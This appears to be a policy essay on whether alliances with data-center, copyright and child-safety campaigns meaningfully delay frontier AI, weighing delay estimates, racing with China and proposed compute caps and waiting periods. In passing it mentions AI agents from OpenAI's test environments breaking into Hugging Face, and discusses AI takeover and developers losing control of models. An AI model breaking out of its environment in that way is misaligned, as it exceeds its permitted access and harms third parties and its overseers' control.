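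Supporters compared the situation to that of an environmental group that finds residents fighting a new coal plant because it will spoil their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the residents but not the group. Supporters thought the group should help anyway, because a lawsuit delays the builder and costs it money, and another site may be hard to find. The residents would also do most of the work, and some might come to care about the climate.

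The comparison between data centers and coal plants has a weakness. Carbon emissions add up, so stopping one coal plant in ten does some good even if the other nine open. The danger from frontier AI depends much more on the most capable model anyone has, so stopping one data center in ten reduces that danger only if it slows the leading developer.

In 2026 both kinds of campaigner marched together in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI, which wants a pause in frontier development, organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, many marchers talked about data centers and water, and illustrators complained that AI companies had copied their work. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with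 very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

### Is a short delay worth having?

Most of the delays estimated so far are short. A $1 billion fine would set Anthropic back about a week at worst, and a Texas permit moratorium lasting until September 2027 would set the industry back about a month. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If he is right, a one-month delay would bring the world only slightly closer to safety.

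Grace warned against treating small effects as zero. She wrote that people worried about AI tend to assume a delay is worthless if it can't last forever, though real outcomes often depend on finite amounts.

Even a month might matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year of extra preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and a month would do a twelfth as much. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, a month's delay would save about 7 million lives on average. But delay would also postpone any cures for diseases that AI may find. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month's delay would lead to 500,000 additional deaths. On these assumptions, a delay is worthwhile if a year of preparation lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

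The weakest assumption is that a one-month delay does a twelfth as much good as a one-year delay. A safety team that knows it has an extra year can start a year-long project, but it may get very little from 12 unexpected one-month delays caused by events such as a county rejecting a permit or a judge taking longer than expected.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic than Lifland about what a year could achieve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. No rule now in force on AI's present harms is likely to delay frontier development that long. A national moratorium on data center construction might, if it lasted well beyond 2028.

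### Would rivals abroad catch up?

American rules slow American developers, including the most cautious ones, while Chinese developers keep working. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Grace used a simple game to question whether countries in this position should race. Two countries can each give up 1 unit to build powerful AI. If only one builds it and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, worth 10 units each. The table shows the average result for the first country.

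| | Second country holds back | Second country builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First country builds | −1 | −6 |

If the chance of disaster is below 45%, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, and if it is above 90%, each does better by holding back. Between those figures, each does best by copying the other, so both should hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

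Grace made these numbers up and noted that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If each country stood to lose 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of disaster reached about 0.9%. Mutual restraint can therefore be the better outcome for a country that takes extinction seriously, even if it thinks extinction is unlikely, but it would still need to persuade its rival.

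Present-harm rules are poorly suited to preventing catastrophe. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If voters banned data centers because of their electricity bills, Chinese officials would have little reason to think Americans were willing to slow AI itself.

Some replies to the worry about China apply to any American slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models and could steal American methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

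Another reply works for limits on research but not for limits on data centers. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A cap on research would leave American companies with all their chips, which they could use to serve customers, but a halt to data center construction would shrink the advantage. If American compute stayed the same for a year while China's tripled, the ratio would fall from nine to three.

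### What would people do with the time?

Extra time helps only if somebody uses it well. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what deliberately pacing AI would mean in practice. He thinks halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder.

A construction ban could make the most dangerous period of AI development shorter and so harder to manage. Chip designers and researchers would keep improving chips and training methods while the ban lasted. When it ended, companies could install much better hardware in many new buildings at once, and models might improve faster than safety researchers or governments could cope with.

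People inside the companies also think they lack the tools for a controlled slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option to slow development so that there would be time for security measures and stronger oversight.

There are some plans for using the time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project published one in July that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on research that they think would gain about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up longer-lasting controls, such as an international agreement.

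Safety researchers don't need a government plan to benefit from a delay, since they can continue their current work. How much they get done depends partly on how many chips they have. In an example Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their proposal, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. A permit freeze lets the company decide how to divide its compute, and it could respond to a shortage of chips by cutting safety research first.

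### Allies with narrower aims

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's data center moratorium when he announced it. They feared that voters would see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, and that Republicans would then reject later proposals to limit AI itself. They also didn't want to be associated with claims about data centers' water use that they considered wrong.

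The 2026 elections weakened the first part of that argument. Greg Abbott, a Republican governor, imposed the country's strictest data center freeze, and in the states with the most construction planned, the nominees for governor who wanted a pause were split about evenly between the parties. But the worry about bad arguments still holds, because a group that wants legislators to trust its account of AI takeover can damage its credibility by exaggerating how much water a data center uses.

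Others warned that lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies, who might think the safety movement was acting in bad faith. The campaigner behind the lawsuit plan replied that years of friendly relations hadn't stopped the companies from building ever larger models. Grace argued that asking for caution doesn't betray AI researchers, since many of them think AI could destroy humanity and don't want to help it do so. People outside the safety movement can also push for a slowdown without damaging the movement's friendships. This is a good reason for authors and residents to run their own campaigns, but a weaker reason for safety groups to fund them.

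The more serious problem is that officials and companies can satisfy the allies separately. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion and kept its models. Gina Hinojosa promised a data center moratorium in Texas, but her conditions for lifting it were about subsidies, union labor and household bills. A cloud company can meet most of those conditions and then open a data center where OpenAI trains its next model.

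Members of the alliance might gain at each other's expense. The White House's offer to trade national child-safety rules for a block on state AI laws could have satisfied some parents' groups while removing state rules on frontier developers. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Congress could reasonably override state laws on child safety, deepfakes and content labels, but not state laws on frontier AI.

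Supporters of the alliance can reply that allies' aims sometimes broaden. Food & Water Watch started by fighting data centers and now opposes advanced AI itself. The child-safety group Heat Initiative joined the November suit that seeks to stop five companies from developing new models.

### Delay is different from a safeguard

Someone has to test a model to find out whether it can help a person build a biological weapon, and months of delay won't reveal that without a test. A data center company could answer every question in the Texas audit without saying what it planned to train. A court order to stop training on unlicensed books could delay a developer for months, and the developer could still release its next model without any safety tests.

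A safeguard may also cause very little delay. A developer can write the risk framework that California's catastrophic-risk law requires while its model trains. Better isolation of OpenAI's test environments might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without slowing research much. A year-long ban on new data centers wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents ran on chips that OpenAI already had.

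Some proposals combine delay with safety testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each substantially more capable model for a fixed period before using it for anything else, even inside the company. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers would first give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that they couldn't test one version and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular model early to deal with a specific incident.

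Ordinary liability falls in between, since it gives a company a reason to be careful but doesn't specify what the company must do. Amodei thinks new safety rules should add to existing liability law without weakening it. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. People who want frontier rules therefore have a reason to defend product-safety law even if it never delays a training run.

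### What direct measures have achieved

Three events in 2026 interrupted frontier developers' work more directly than any present-harm rule.

In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, puts the interruption at 20 days. That is quick compared with copyright cases, which take years. But the controls removed models that were already finished, and there is no public sign that they delayed the next one.

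OpenAI paused training for 11 days in late September. The pause probably delayed its progress by less than that, because researchers can plan experiments and analyze earlier results while training is stopped.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company wanted to improve alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend) and protection against model theft.

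*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and they would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these measures would delay advanced AI. The last row of the table comes from Larsen and Dean, and the other rows come from Lifland.

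| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |
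| A 15% cap on the compute used to make models more capable, from January 2027 | About a year until AI research starts to accelerate out of control |

A six-week delay in starting pretraining can delay dangerous capabilities by as little as two or three days, because pretraining is only part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting and improving their methods, so the next model will start training late but may be better than it would have been in November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was considering Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland also thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer than his model's estimate.

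The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might become extremely dangerous after six more generations of Anthropic's models. If each wait stopped progress completely, six waits would add 84 days.

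The waits don't stop progress completely, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

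By the simpler formula used earlier, a national halt to data center construction throughout 2028 would delay the industry by seven to eight months. That is longer than the delay from a 60–90-day wait but shorter than the delay from Larsen and Dean's cap. The comparison is loose because the formula measures delays in compute, while the AI Futures Project's model estimates delays in particular abilities. Still, it suggests that only the most extreme data center proposal could match a strong limit on research.

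### Bills to block models or limit their progress

Congress hasn't passed any of these direct limits. As of early December, pending bills would let the government block dangerous models or limit how fast capabilities grow. The length of any delay would depend on where officials set the limits and how often they used their powers. A power to block public releases would do little to slow research if developers could still use the models internally, so Amodei wants any such power to cover training and internal use too.

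Lifland supports giving the government that power, but thinks disputes over whether a model is too dangerous are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is so poor. He would rather limit the compute companies use to make models more capable, which auditors can measure more easily than risk.

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose such limits with almost no preparation. As an emergency measure, it could make companies use all of their compute to serve customers. Later it could require, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for openly published safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Eventually the government might limit the risk itself, and they give the example of a 1% limit on existential risk per month for AI companies. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so the level of protection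 would depend heavily on the limit officials chose.

### What the model assumes

The estimates come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the number and quality of a developer's chips with improvements in the developer's methods. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more programming and then more of the judgment involved in research, which speeds up progress further.

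The modelers first have to decide how much effective compute a developer needs to automate programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to estimate this from how much AI already speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up factor and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes programmers twice as fast today, the result is 1, and after two doublings programmers would be five times as fast. This method assumes that the trend will continue.

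The model also includes an assumption about how quickly AI gets better at choosing worthwhile experiments. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed part of this assumption. He thinks AI will be slow to learn whether a gain on a test will make an AI system more useful in the real world, because that is hard to measure. If this skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, his version predicts an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it improves one-sixth as fast, the predicted date is February 2029.

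That one change moves the date by 20 months, more than any measure in the table does. The estimated delays can still be useful, because a waiting period could delay the date by a month or two whether it was originally 2027 or 2029. But the difference between an estimated delay of two days and one of three deserves little weight.

In the model, compute grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, whatever happens to AI or the economy, so the standard forecast doesn't include a permit freeze, a construction ban or a market crash. To find out what a moratorium would do, the modelers would have to lower the growth rate themselves.

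Whether to campaign against data centers depends heavily on when powerful AI is forecast to arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They brought their forecasts forward in November after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Most of the data centers opening in 2027 are already under construction, so new permit limits would mainly reduce the compute available in 2028. Most of the delay would come too late if these forecasters are right, but it could come in time if the slower version of ronbodkin's forecast is right.

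### Do these campaigns build support for stronger rules?

If present-harm rules delay frontier development only slightly, the case for joining the campaigns rests mostly on their political effects. Campaigners hope that people who first object to a data center will later support limits on frontier AI. These objectors might instead consider the problem solved once the builder moves away or pays their electricity bills.

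The London march is slight evidence of growth. Transformer reports that it peaked at about 300 people, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. That is still tiny by London standards, and Transformer doesn't say how many marchers already cared about extinction or changed their minds that day. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

The ballot results are much larger in scale but harder to interpret. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local measures in November, but the same voters might not support a cap on AI research, which would do nothing about noise or power bills. Krueger thinks the broader backlash amounts to a demand for a pause, but none of these measures proposed one.

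Present harms may not be the best way to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. But someone who fears autonomous weapons won't necessarily support a limit on OpenAI's research.

The direct measures of 2026 don't seem to have come from present-harm campaigns. OpenAI's pause followed a security failure. Amodei's call in September to slow down was partly a reaction to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. By the same evening, as Parekh describes, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, though Nvidia's chief executive had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Leicht expects policymakers to try pacing AI before long, probably because of rapid progress, harmful misuse and incidents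 in which developers lose control of models. Public anger about data centers may have made executives and politicians more willing to act, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their other worries.

Researchers could test the effect on support fairly cheaply by showing randomly chosen people a campaign message about power bills, one about extinction, or both, and then asking whether they would support a limit on frontier training. They could also check whether legislators who vote for data center limits go on to sponsor frontier bills more often than similar colleagues. If many did, a campaign that delayed AI by only ten days could still be valuable to people worried about extinction. If voters lost interest as soon as their electricity bills fell, safety groups would do better to spend their money on frontier bills.
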